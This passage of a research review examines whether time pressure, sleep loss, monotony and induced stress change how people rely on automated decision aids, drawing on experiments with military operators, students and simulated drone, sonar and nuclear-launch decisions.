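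The severity of time pressure is harder to compare, because the ratio of two time limits does not measure pressure. Rieger and Manzey halved the time available, and Tatasciore and Loft did roughly the same. Salatino and colleagues cut it by almost three quarters, yet report no effect on decisions. Their participants were nearly perfect on the clear-cut scenarios when results from both limits were pooled, which suggests that four seconds was enough to read a simple scenario and act on it. If so, the 15-second limit was very generous and the 4-second limit only moderately tight. Without unhurried decision times or a manipulation check, one cannot tell whether operators withstood the pressure or the deadline was too mild to create much.

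The order of advice explains less than the experiments by Rastogi and Cao suggest. Hua and colleagues and Rosbach and colleagues both collected an unaided answer first, which should have made hurried people more likely to keep it, but still found more reliance with less time. Perhaps their participants had little confidence in their first answers, which were based on a two-second look at two strangers or were quick guesses at a percentage. The pathologists had also given their first answers two weeks earlier and may not have remembered them.

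Whether time pressure increases reliance probably depends most on how long it takes to discover that the aid is wrong. An operator can reject an order to bomb an obviously unsuitable target within a few seconds, but nobody can count the tumour cells in an image that fast. The same aid may make some errors that are quick to detect and others that are slow. If a friend-or-foe aid labels an aircraft "foe" while the next line of the display shows a valid friendly identification signal, a hurried operator may well catch the mistake, but a short deadline may leave no time to find one that takes a call to another unit.

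## How is fatigue produced in a trial, and does it make people trust the aid more?

The clearest experiment on sleep loss and decision aids found that tired people were less ready to accept whatever the aid recommended, even though checking its advice takes effort and they had less to spare. Later studies also give little sign that fatigue makes people defer to software, but they tired their participants in very different ways and none is conclusive.

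### Ways of tiring people

Total sleep deprivation means keeping people awake through at least one whole night. In *Physiological Monitoring Under Varied Conditions of Workload and Fatigue* (Kelley, Vogl and colleagues, 2026), the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory kept helicopter pilots awake for 34 hours. Wrist monitors confirmed that the pilots had slept at least six hours the night before. They had no caffeine during the study or for at least 16 hours beforehand. While awake, they did simulated flights, simulated shooting and computer tasks on a schedule, with regular meals and an hour of exercise a day. A member of the research team stayed with them throughout for safety and to keep them awake. Afterwards they could sleep for up to 13.5 hours before a physician spoke to them and released them. One of the 11 pilots withdrew partway through because of discomfort from fatigue.

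The same laboratory has studied sleep loss for decades. In *The Impact of Task Length on Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB) Performance*, for example, Caldwell, Ramspott and Gardner (1998) tested sleep-deprived people on an earlier version of the multitasking test that Kelley and colleagues used.

A night without sleep combines two causes of fatigue. The need for sleep grows with every hour awake, while the body clock raises and lowers alertness over each 24 hours, with a low point in the early morning. The two can offset each other for much of the day. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, kept trained military sonar operators awake for more than 24 hours and estimated their alertness on a scale from 0 to 100. Average alertness was 83 before a 7 a.m. session and 87 before a 6 p.m. session,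 despite the eleven extra hours awake. It then fell to 69 soon after midnight and 58 at 7 a.m. the next day.

Researchers can separate the effects of lost sleep and the body clock by testing people at the same hour on successive days, so that the time awake differs but the body clock is at the same point. Testing the body clock's low point without lost sleep is harder, because participants would have to go to bed in the early evening, sleep properly and get up at perhaps two in the morning for a session at four. Most night studies don't attempt this, so they measure the combined effect of lost sleep and time of day.

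Soldiers on a long operation may sleep only a few hours a night for a week, rather than go without sleep for one night. Researchers can reproduce this by limiting participants' time in bed, but they have to control or monitor each person's sleep for several nights, and studies of decision aids have rarely done so. *Strategy development pilot study of sleep-restricted operators using small satellites with displays* (Schneider, Saenz-Otero and colleagues, 2018) is closely related. It compared rested and sleep-restricted sessions in which people supervised small satellites using a display that could add cues about the satellites' motion. People who were well rested in their first session made better use of the added cues. Schneider and colleagues suggest that rest helps people form a good mental model of a system while they are learning it. If so, a trial that introduces operators to an aid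 when they are already tired may partly measure how badly they learned to use it.

Fatigue can also come from the work itself, so researchers can tire well-rested people in an afternoon, rather than overnight, by giving them a long task with little to do. *Fatigue automation and autonomy*, a review chapter on driving and uncrewed vehicles, says that working with automation can tire operators and that tired operators may use the automation less well. In a trial, the decision aid may therefore contribute to the operators' fatigue.

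### Confirming that people are tired

A wrist-worn activity monitor, or actigraph, records movement, and software estimates when the wearer was asleep from long still periods. Researchers use it to check that participants slept normally before a trial and stayed awake during it. This matters most when participants go home between sessions, as Smith and colleagues' participants did after the first session. Smith and colleagues recruited 41 people but analysed only 36, because they could not confirm that the other five had stayed awake.

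An actigraph can show that participants lost sleep, but not that the lost sleep fatigued them as intended. Smith and colleagues' alertness scores have the same limitation, because a mathematical model calculated them from each person's sleep history and the time of day.

The usual behavioural test for fatigue is the Psychomotor Vigilance Task. For several minutes, the participant responds as quickly as possible each time a signal appears, at unpredictable moments. Tired people respond more slowly and sometimes miss the signal, which researchers call a lapse. The task is dull and needs almost no skill, so interest and practice do little to hide fatigue. Kelley and colleagues used a three-minute version in which pilots wore a wristband and opened a closed fist whenever a light appeared.

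People can rate how sleepy they feel on scales such as the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (very sleepy and fighting sleep). Smith and colleagues' participants averaged 4.0 before the first session and 8.1 before the last. These ratings can detect reluctance as well as reduced capacity, but only if people answer honestly, and service members may not want to admit that they are struggling.

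Performance on the main task is a poor check of fatigue, because people can be very tired without doing noticeably worse. Over 34 hours in Kelley and colleagues' study, sleepiness ratings, reaction times and lapses rose, and pilots got worse at spotting target sequences in a stream of digits. They still named the ink colour of printed colour words with over 90% accuracy, and their shooting did not change significantly. However, four of the nine pilots in the shooting analysis had already scored as "unqualified" in their first session of the extended visit, so they had little room to get worse.

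*Same Mission, Different Signals*, a poster from the laboratory (USAARL), examined the multitasking test in ten of these pilots. Scores fell sharply when the test became more demanding, but time awake showed up more clearly in pupil size and electrical activity in the brain than in the scores. Unchanged scores in a trial would therefore not be enough to conclude that operators were fresh.

### A night shift with one wrong diagnosis

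In 2011 Juliane Reichenbach, Linda Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey of the Berlin Institute of Technology published an experiment on whether sleep loss makes people follow a faulty aid. Their 32 participants, all engineering students, supervised a simulated life-support system that automatically kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits until something broke. An alarm then sounded, and the student had to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took. As side tasks, students also recorded the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicked on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

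Half the students had an aid that diagnosed each fault and left the remaining steps to them. The other half had a more automated aid, which also carried out those steps once the student confirmed its diagnosis. Students could check the aid's diagnosis against tank levels, flow readings and graphs. The screen hid each of these until the student clicked on it, then showed it for ten seconds, so the researchers could record what each student looked at.

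Each student worked a day session starting at 10 a.m. and a night session starting at 4 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half the students did the night session first. Each session had five 40-minute blocks of six faults each. Students worked alone in the first and last blocks and had the aid in the middle three. The aid's first 36 diagnoses for each student, over the two sessions, were all correct. It then misdiagnosed an extra fault at the end of the fourth block of the second session, which was the day session for 16 students and the night session for the other 16.

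| Measure | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness rating (1 to 7) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Average reaction time in the vigilance task | 293 ms | 309 ms |
| Time from alarm to first repair order, with an aid | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |
| Share of the necessary readings checked | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

At night, students spent longer verifying the aid's diagnoses and looked at more of the readings they needed. By day, the seven students who made the commission error, accepting a wrong diagnosis from the aid, had opened on average 61.5% of the readings needed to check it, while the nine who caught it had opened all of them. The seven had also checked less and less as the session went on, unlike the nine.

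Reichenbach and colleagues had reason to expect the reverse, because sleep-deprived operators in earlier studies of similar control tasks without such aids had gathered less information. The researchers suggest that the tired students knew they were more likely to make mistakes and took more care to avoid them. This would fit Hockey's compensatory control model if the students treated checking as part of the main job. They rated their effort higher at night and responded more slowly to the icon as the night session went on, even when they had an aid. Their carbon dioxide records did not get worse in the same way.

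The more automated aid clearly helped students at night, but it may have left them less able to work without it. Students who used it dealt with faults as quickly at night as by day, while those with the simpler aid were slower at night in the first block in which they had it. But when the researchers removed the aids for the last block, the students who had used the more automated one were much slower at night than by day, and the others were not. The statistical evidence for this pattern was borderline (p = 0.05). If this effect is real, a crew whose more automated aid failed during the night would be less ready to manage without it than a crew used to a simpler aid.

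### How much the Berlin result can support

The difference between seven errors and one is based on a single decision by each student. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.04. If one more student had followed the wrong diagnosis at night, the p-value would have been about 0.11. The evidence on verification is stronger because all 32 students contributed to it in both sessions, although the differences were only about three seconds and five percentage points.

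The students may not have been very tired. Their average reaction time in the vigilance task was only 16 milliseconds longer at night, about 5%. They were probably more tired by the time of the wrong diagnosis, because they did the vigilance task before the first block, at least two hours and forty minutes earlier. Their sleepiness ratings also rose through the night. Still, a soldier on a third night of broken sleep could be much more tired than they were.

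The work was also light, with a fault about every seven minutes and simple side tasks. Reichenbach and colleagues suggest that opening the readings may have helped the students stay awake. If so, the extra checking might occur only when people have little else to do, and a tired air-defence crew with thirty aircraft on the screen might not do it.

Finally, the researchers had told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and had warned them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair. The tired students put more effort into this checking, which they knew they were supposed to do. The result is encouraging for an army that trains its operators to verify. It is weaker evidence about a unit whose commander mostly wants the queue cleared, since tired operators there might try to keep up their speed instead.

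### Two hours of monotony

Ryan Wohleber and colleagues (2019) studied fatigue without sleep loss. They had 131 students at the University of Central Florida supervise four simulated drones for two hours, with few demands on their attention. In the harder of two surveillance tasks, the aid marked some of the tanks in a picture for attack, and the student had 20 seconds to authorise or refuse the strike. Friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly in dimensions and gun barrels. The aid's recommendations were right 86.7% of the time for one group and 60% for the other.

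The monotony tired the students, as intended. Their ratings of their energy, motivation and alertness fell by about 1.3 standard deviations, a very large drop. On the harder task, they agreed with the aid less as time passed, and the decline was steeper for the group with the worse aid. This is the opposite of what would happen if tired people saved effort by letting the aid decide. On the easier task, which was to count green diamonds on a map, agreement showed no clear trend. Wohleber and colleagues suggest that evaluating the aid's advice is an extra task, which the students dropped as they tired.

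Another possible explanation is that the students learned how often the aid was wrong. Those with the 60% aid had two hours to do so, which would account for their steeper decline. The students who reported the least engagement at the end depended on the aid as much as the others did, which also counts against fatigue as the cause. A third group that took regular breaks would have helped to separate the two explanations, since its members would have had the same experience of the aid with less fatigue.

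Among students with the worse aid, accuracy on the tank task dropped after about 45 minutes and stayed low for an hour, so agreement did not fall simply because the students had become more discerning. Accuracy recovered in the last 15 minutes, when the students could see from the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes. Because it recovered so quickly, the students had probably lost motivation more than ability.

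Wohleber and colleagues cite a driving experiment by Catherine Neubauer and colleagues that found a different pattern, with fatigued drivers more likely to switch on automated driving. The two results are compatible if tired people welcome automation that relieves them of a task but neglect automation that gives them more to evaluate. In principle, most military decision aids give the operator more to evaluate, because a human has to approve the recommendation. But if the operator accepts recommendations without evaluating them, the aid relieves them of the task instead.

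### Service members awake for a day

Smith and colleagues had active-duty personnel, formally trained in the task, search sonar images of the sea floor for objects that might be threats. An aid drew a dashed circle around possible targets, and the operator accepted or rejected each circle. The aid missed some targets and circled some harmless objects, at rates similar to those of systems in service. The researchers could not disclose these rates for security reasons.

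Each operator did four sessions, starting at seven in the morning, six in the evening, about half past midnight and seven the next morning. They had the aid in the last two sessions and in one of the first two.

| Measure, with the aid | Rested | After midnight | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong circles accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Right circles rejected | 22% | 17% | 19% |
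| Trust rating (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

Neither overreliance nor underreliance visibly grew, but the evidence is weaker for overreliance. Smith and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change and no change. For underreliance (rejecting right circles), the data favoured no change by almost ten to one. For overreliance (accepting wrong circles), the factor was 1.01, meaning that the data fitted both possibilities equally well. Smith and colleagues read this as no difference, but it is closer to an inconclusive result.

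The operators clearly became worse at judging when they were right. They rated their confidence in every detection from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated how well these ratings separated correct detections from false alarms, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The score fell from 0.75 when the operators were rested to 0.70 the next morning, mainly because their average confidence in false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5. In real missions, commanders use such ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object. Tired operators could therefore cause harm by reporting more confidence in false alarms, even if they found as many targets as before.

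Tired operators trusted the aid less but relied on it about as much, so researchers using only a questionnaire would have wrongly concluded that they were relying on it less.

It is hard to say how much of this came from fatigue. All the operators first used the aid when rested and last used it when exhausted, so by the time they were most tired they had also seen the most false alarms in total, which alone could have lowered their trust. Smith and colleagues argue against this because ratings of familiarity with the aid did not change, but operators could have become more fed up with the aid without feeling more familiar with it. The average session with the aid also shortened from 103 minutes to 73, and false alarms became less frequent, which suggests practice or haste.

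The design also can't show whether the aid protected tired operators, because the only unaided session took place in the morning or evening of the first day, when they were alert. In an earlier study by the same group, operators without the aid also kept up their performance through a night awake. Smith and colleagues therefore attribute the sustained performance mostly to the operators' experience. To test the aid's contribution, they would have needed some operators to work without it in the early hours of the morning, but they had access to these specialists only for a limited training period.

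### Does fatigue make people more discriminating?

One small study raises the possibility that tired operators pay more attention to how good an aid is. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) tested 22 US Army drone operators in the evening. The operators had been on duty for more than 12 hours, starting with physical training at about 5:30 am. They spent an hour searching for a person in a busy civilian area and checking an aid's alerts about enemy armoured vehicles. The aid was 90% accurate for half of the operators and 70% accurate for the other half.

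Two standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between the groups, although the difference in accuracy was supposed to produce one. The groups did differ on a single question about whether operators believed the system rather than themselves when uncertain. Wilson and colleagues then divided the operators by how tired they said they were. Estimated trust was 0.4 points higher in the accurate aid than in the inaccurate one among the least tired operators, and 5.0 points higher among the most tired. This interaction between fatigue and accuracy was statistically significant.

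Wilson and colleagues connect this finding to the Berlin experiment and to Wohleber and colleagues' results, but it is weak evidence. With 22 people divided among two aids and three levels of fatigue, each group had fewer than four people on average. The researchers did not assign the levels of fatigue, so the operators who felt most tired may have differed from the rest in other ways. Wilson and colleagues recorded how often operators clicked on the aid's suggestions but did not report the results, so the finding is about stated trust, not reliance. They had also hoped to test rested operators, but the operators had only one free day a week and none volunteered for a simulator session on that day.

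Mass General Brigham's *Quantifying and Developing Countermeasures for the Effect of Fatigue-Related Stressors* was a more direct test, but no results on trust seem to have been published. The registered trial covered sleep deprivation, trust and the use of automation in supervising robots. It enrolled 22 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 40 with experience in engineering or programming, and excluded anyone who had used caffeine, alcohol, tobacco or medication in the previous three weeks. All the volunteers were in one sleep-deprived group, so a comparison with a rested state would have required testing the same people at another time. Brigham and Women's Hospital, the sponsor, started the trial in April 2016, completed it in May 2018 and last updated its registration that July. Schneider and colleagues' satellite study, published later in 2018, is on a related subject, but it is unclear whether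 the two are connected.

### Advice that people cannot check

In one experiment, sleep loss did make people rely more on advice from other people. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (Häusser, Leder and colleagues, 2016) used the judge-advisor design with 96 students, who estimated flight distances between pairs of European cities. Forty-six had been awake for 24 hours, and 50 had slept normally. The advice came from one of two earlier participants. The students knew that one adviser had ranked 7th out of 100 for accuracy and the other 52nd.

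The sleep-deprived students moved 43% of the way towards the advice on average, compared with 34% for the rested students. Most of the difference came from their response to the mediocre adviser (34% compared with 22%). The difference for the good adviser (53% compared with 47%) was not statistically significant.

The mediocre adviser was not much less accurate than the students, so the sleep-deprived students' greater reliance on that advice was not necessarily poor judgement. The adviser's estimates were off by 55% on average, compared with 52% for the sleep-deprived students' first estimates and 46% for the rested students'. When two estimates are about equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight for the advice is about 0.5. Both groups gave the mediocre adviser less weight than that, but the tired students were closer to it. With the good adviser's help, the tired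 students' average error was 23%, about the same as the rested students' 24%. They gained somewhat less than the rested students from the mediocre adviser, though the difference was not significant.

Tired people therefore took more advice in this experiment but followed a wrong diagnosis less often in the Berlin one. One experiment used human advisers and the other used software, which may explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that the life-support students could check the readings, while the students estimating distances had nothing to check. People who know they are impaired may try to compensate by checking the evidence when they can and relying on the adviser when they can't. No experiment seems to have tested this directly by giving sleep-deprived people the same aid with and without access to the evidence. If this explanation is right, the reassuring results should hold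 for a friend-or-foe aid whose operator can call up the flight data, but may not hold for one that shows little more than a label.

### When conditions change

Checking a diagnosis against a fixed list of readings is also the kind of work that a night without sleep impairs least. In *The impact of sleep deprivation on decision making* (2000), Harrison and Horne conclude that short-term sleep loss largely spares performance on complex tasks that follow rules and logic, apparently because people find them interesting and try harder. It does impair people's ability to deal with the unexpected, revise a plan, ignore distractions and communicate well. A crew could therefore verify labels correctly all night and still fail to notice that the enemy had started doing something the aid was not built to recognise.

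Ferguson, in *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, describes a Washington State University experiment in which 26 adults lived in a sleep laboratory for six days and 13 of them went 62 hours without sleep. All the participants saw a series of numbers and had less than a second to respond to each or hold back. Responding to some numbers earned a pretend cash reward, while responding to others brought a penalty, and both groups gradually learned which were which. The researchers then reversed the rule without telling them. The rested participants learned the new rule within 8 to 16 numbers, but the sleep-deprived participants were still getting almost nothing right after 40.

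The people in the 62-hour study were awake about three times as long as the students in Berlin, and their task involved no aid and allowed no time to think. But the same difficulty could arise with an aid that becomes less accurate during a mission, perhaps because the enemy has begun to jam its sensors. In the Berlin experiment the aid made one mistake, and its users worked without it in the next block, so nobody had to notice that it had become unreliable. Operators who check every label against the data don't need to notice such a change, because they will catch each new error. Those who have learned over many quiet hours that the aid is nearly always right, and who check only now and then, would have to learn while short of sleep that this is no longer true.

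## Can a trial make a decision feel as if lives depend on it?

A trial can impose a real deadline or a night without sleep, but nobody dies when an operator in a simulator gets a label wrong. Experimenters can compensate in two ways. They can raise the stakes by paying for right answers, charging for wrong ones, making operators answer to a commander or showing them whom a mistake would kill. Or they can provoke a bodily stress response directly, with a hostile interview, ice water, the threat of an electric shock or loud noise.

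Raising the stakes mainly changes how much an operator wants to be right, while a physical stressor changes heart rate, hormones and attention. An operator playing for a month's pay may be very keen to do well but quite calm, while one with a hand in ice water may be distressed without caring any more than before about the aircraft on the screen. In the few experiments that have tested it, raising the stakes mostly did not make people take more care over an aid's advice.

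### Money and a frightening diagnosis

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) asked online participants to diagnose a made-up bone disease from X-rays of imaginary creatures built out of eight blocks. A creature was ill if it showed at least two of the listed symptoms. Participants judged 40 X-rays alone, then the same 40 in a different order with advice from an AI that was right about 28 of them.

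Johnson recruited 60 people and analysed data from 52, with 24 in the low-stakes group and 28 in the high-stakes group. The low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and that they would lose part of a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. The high-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive, and saw a warning on the screen. They would lose part of a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%, and all of it at 75%. Everyone received £4.50 in the end.

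With the AI's advice, the high-stakes group spent longer on each X-ray but was no more accurate, and it accepted significantly more of the AI's errors. Johnson had predicted the opposite. Deferring to the AI was also not a good way to protect the bonus. Accepting all the advice would have scored 70%, leaving the low-stakes group about two-thirds of its bonus and the high-stakes group nothing.

The statistical evidence is weak. The reported effect size for overreliance implies a p-value very close to 0.05. On a narrower measure, participants kept a right answer that the AI wrongly contradicted a median of 42% of the time with low stakes and 33% with high stakes (p = 0.054). The difference in decision time, 0.44 standard deviations, would not normally be significant in a two-sided test with groups this small.

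Johnson also concludes that people with high stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, but the published odds ratios suggest that longer deliberation neither helped nor harmed them. In the low-stakes group, the odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice were about three times as high when a decision took one standard deviation longer. In the high-stakes group, the corresponding ratio was 3.09 × 0.32, or about 1.

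It is also uncertain whether the high-stakes group felt that more was at stake. Both groups gave the task's importance a median rating of 5 out of 5, so the high-stakes group's median could not have been higher than the low-stakes group's. The money, the story and the warning all changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used money to create pressure, without a made-up scenario. Their 302 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. For eight reviews, they earned 50 cents for each right answer. For another eight, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. Participants took about 30 seconds per review either way, although the researchers had expected the threat of loss to make them slower and better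 at using the advice. With two of the three versions of the aid, participants were slightly less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong if they could lose money.

Participants may have had no way of doing better. People working alone identify fake reviews in this collection only about 55% of the time, and the AI was correct on exactly half of the reviews the researchers chose. With these payments, participants needed to be right about 62% of the time to avoid losing money, so they had reason to worry but little evidence to examine more closely.

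An experiment on accountability suggests that extra care is more useful when operators have something to check. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) made some students accountable for their accuracy or overall performance in a simulated flight task where students could check an aid's advice against instrument readings. The students held accountable in these ways made fewer automation-bias errors than the others. Haduong and Smith cite a contrary result by Gazit and colleagues (2023), in which the pressure of responsibility made managers' reliance on AI less appropriate, but that study asked managers about their behaviour rather than observing it.

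Researchers can easily make operators in a military trial accountable by telling them that they will have to justify each decision to a commander afterwards. This is closer to service life than offering a bonus, though operators know that they won't be court-martialled for a mistake in a simulation.

### Showing people whom they might kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission to 12 places, some occupied by violent enemies and others by civilians. To make the decisions feel more serious, they first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation that a drone strike causes. They also told participants that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so participants couldn't avoid blame by never firing.

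At each place, eight aerial photographs appeared for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for "enemy" and four with a symbol for "ally". One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or ally. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had said that it could process such images but could make mistakes. It agreed half the time, whether or not the participant was right.

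| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 US adults, online |
| First answers correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants almost never changed their answers. The reversal rates include cases in which participants corrected a wrong first answer. If first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot then disagreed, the figures for the first experiment imply that participants reversed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. The same calculation for the second experiment gives about 70% of right answers and 62% of wrong ones. This second result conflicts with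 the researchers' finding that people were less likely to reverse right answers, so the assumption may not hold for that experiment.

Participants had some reason to switch. In the first experiment, those who changed their answer had been 49% confident in it on average, compared with 66% for those who kept theirs. In the second, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Someone who is half sure and believes a partner is better at the task should usually accept the partner's answer. The belief was wrong, but participants had little chance to find out because they never learned which answers were correct.

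The experiments are evidence that people can care about a lethal decision and still follow worthless advice. They don't show what effect the photographs had, because no group did the same task without them. Participants might have reversed more answers if the photographs had shown empty warehouses. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task was not particularly stressful, so the results are little guide to how frightened people would behave.

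How easily a person can judge the evidence may matter more than how grave the decision is. In the West Point experiment, cadets and members of the public seldom switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, but they had several seconds to look at each aircraft. Participants in the drone experiment had to remember a symbol they had seen only briefly among seven others.

The kind of advice may also affect how operators respond. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood right and wrong. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. People may not act on the views they state. But if operators accept a machine's reading of an image more readily than its moral judgement, an aid that labels a building "enemy" could influence them more than one that recommends firing at it.

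### The nuclear launch simulation

Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg created the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation in which the participant plays the president of the United States and has little time to make a decision with enormous consequences. In *15 minutes to save the world*, the journalist Borger (2021) describes taking part. A siren sounds in the Oval Office, and a military officer leads the president to an underground bunker. A voice reports 299 missiles on their way from Russia and an estimated 2 million American deaths. A general warns that the country will lose its land-based missiles if the president hasn't decided by the time the clock on the table reaches zero.

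The officer then presents three options for retaliation. The mildest would kill 5 to 15 million Russians and the most severe 30 to 45 million. The siren keeps going until the president thinks of ordering someone to turn it off, which took Borger a few minutes. When he asked whether a cyber attack might have caused the alarm, his aides could not be sure.

*15 Minutes to Save the World*, a page from IFSH, Kütt's institute in Hamburg, describes the experience as a simulation of the president's psychological and physical stress. But the researchers were mainly interested in choices. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, a partner in the project, they wanted to know which options people consider valid and what information and advice matter to them. They collected data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021. In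 *Nuclear Biscuit*, Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of what participants did and of interviews held afterwards, but no heart rate or hormone data.

*Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's summary of an interview with Weiner, reports that two-thirds of participants chose to launch nuclear weapons even when they had heard that the alarm might be false. In their summary, published by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt conclude that the results cast doubt on the expectation that a president would decide rationally during an attack.

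The launch rate alone doesn't measure how much the clock and the siren contributed. To measure that, the researchers would need a comparison group with the same facts and options but no siren and plenty of time. The list of options may also have had a large influence. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a survey experiment by Weiner in which more people declined to launch when the list included "don't launch". Survey respondents hear no sirens, so some of what looks like panic in the bunker could be an effect of the options offered.

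The simulation doesn't contain a decision aid, but the officer's briefcase limits the options the decision-maker sees, much as an aid does when it offers three courses of action. A trial that records only whether operators accept or reject the options on the screen would miss cases where the best course was not among them.

Weiner also told Borger that some people seemed to pick an option just to get the experience over with. Any sufficiently unpleasant simulation could have this effect. If pressing "accept" ends the noise and the shouting, participants may follow the advice for a reason that doesn't apply in battle, where accepting a label doesn't end the danger.

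Virtual reality can also produce a bodily response. In an experiment reported by Scientific American, scenes designed to provoke anger or arousal did so much more strongly than a neutral scene, and monitoring equipment recorded responses such as a spike in heart rate. Neither emotion is the same as fear of being killed, but the experiment shows that immersion can affect more than a participant's wish to do well.

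### Provoking stress directly

The most common laboratory method is the Trier Social Stress Test, a fake job interview that Clemens Kirschbaum and colleagues introduced in 1993. *Cognitive appraisal modulates Theta Burst Stimulation effects on stress-reactive rumination and affect* describes a version in which participants have three minutes to prepare a speech about their strengths. They then speak for five minutes to two people in white lab coats, who ignore every attempt at friendliness. Next, they take an unexpected arithmetic test, counting backwards aloud from 2,081 in steps of 13 for five minutes. After each mistake they start again, and the interviewers press them to be faster and more accurate however well they do. Participants also believe that behavioural experts will study a video of their performance, and they don't know how long any of it will last.

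The test makes people fear that others will judge them badly and gives them no control over that judgement. *Social Media under the Skin*, a study of 112 students, reports that the test reliably stresses most participants. Heart rate rises almost at once and falls within minutes of the end. Cortisol, a hormone that the body releases more slowly, usually peaks ten to twenty minutes after the interview and can stay raised for about an hour. What people do afterwards also affects recovery, which took longer for the students in that study who used Facebook. An operator who starts labelling aircraft straight after the interview is therefore in a different bodily state from one who starts twenty minutes later, and that difference alone could make two trials disagree.

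Speaking and doing sums are also tiring, so experimenters need a control group that does both without the threat. In *Alcohol craving under stress in healthy young men*, the control participants talked about their last holiday and did easy arithmetic, alone in a room.

The interview involves no physical danger, and it has nothing to do with the decisions that follow. In combat, operators fear the same approaching aircraft they have to identify, whereas a participant who has just left the interview may still be thinking about the interviewers. *The Interaction Between Physical and Psychosocial Stressors* describes a way to bring the source of stress closer to the task. Participants trained in police traffic stops, then played an officer dealing with a driver. The driver was an actor who was either calm or aggressive and whose facial behaviour followed that of the Trier interviewers. The equivalent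 for an air-defence trial might be a stony-faced senior officer who stands behind the operator and questions each label.

A quicker method is to have participants hold a hand in cold water, usually close to freezing, for up to about three minutes. This hurts and raises blood pressure within a minute, but most of the response fades soon after they take the hand out. Cortisol rises less than in the Trier test unless the experimenter also watches and films them. Participants can stop at any moment, which makes the method easier to justify ethically but removes much of the helplessness. The method also occupies a hand, so an operator who uses a mouse and a radio would normally have to do it before the task.

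An experimenter can put operators under stress by threatening them with mild electric shocks while they make decisions. The experimenter attaches electrodes, finds a level that the operator considers unpleasant but tolerable, and explains that shocks may come at any time while, for example, the border of the screen is red, but not while it is green. Few shocks are needed because the stress comes from waiting for one. People startle more easily and sweat more while the border is red, and calm down soon after it turns green, so the same operator can work under threat and in safety several times within an hour. However, the danger is small, and the operator's decisions usually don't affect it.

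Experimenters also play unpredictable bursts of loud noise through headphones. The stress response is usually weaker than in the Trier test, and people get used to the noise. Experimenters must also limit its volume and duration to protect participants' hearing. Noise drowns out speech, so a crew may stop checking labels by radio because they can't hear the reply, not because they are too stressed to ask. Some laboratory protocols are even harder to interpret because they combine several demands. *Wearable-Based Affect Recognition* reviews one that combined calculation, a logical puzzle, memorisation, time pressure and distracting sounds.

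### How stressed people use advice

Very few experiments provoke acute stress and then measure reliance on an automated aid. *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction* (Yang, Zhu and Rau, 2026) seems to be the only clear example from 2024 to 2026. The researchers asked 36 people to read about a COVID-19 emergency and imagine themselves in it for three minutes. The events were mild, moderate or severe, with 12 people at each level. Participants then made choices about life in quarantine, such as which supplies to stock, and could change each choice after seeing an AI's recommendation.

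Imagining the scenario caused stress, at least in the severe group, whose negative feelings and skin conductance both rose significantly. That group trusted the AI significantly less than the mild group did, averaging 3.7 out of 7 compared with 4.7. But the groups did not differ significantly in how often they switched to the AI's choice.

The severe group switched more than the mild group when choosing supplies for other people, at 55% compared with 30%, but with 12 people in each group this could easily be chance. In interviews, six of the 12 in the severe group said they gave the AI's advice more weight when choosing for others, because they thought it would know better what most people need. If the effect is real, lower trust and higher reliance can occur in the same person. It would also matter for commanders, who routinely decide for others. None of the problems had a right answer,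 so the experiment can't show whether anyone relied on the AI too much or too little.

Yang and colleagues cite earlier studies by Satterfield and colleagues (2017) and Litaker and Mayhorn (2020) as evidence that stress reduces both trust in intelligent systems and reliance on them. Their own experiment supports only the claim about trust.

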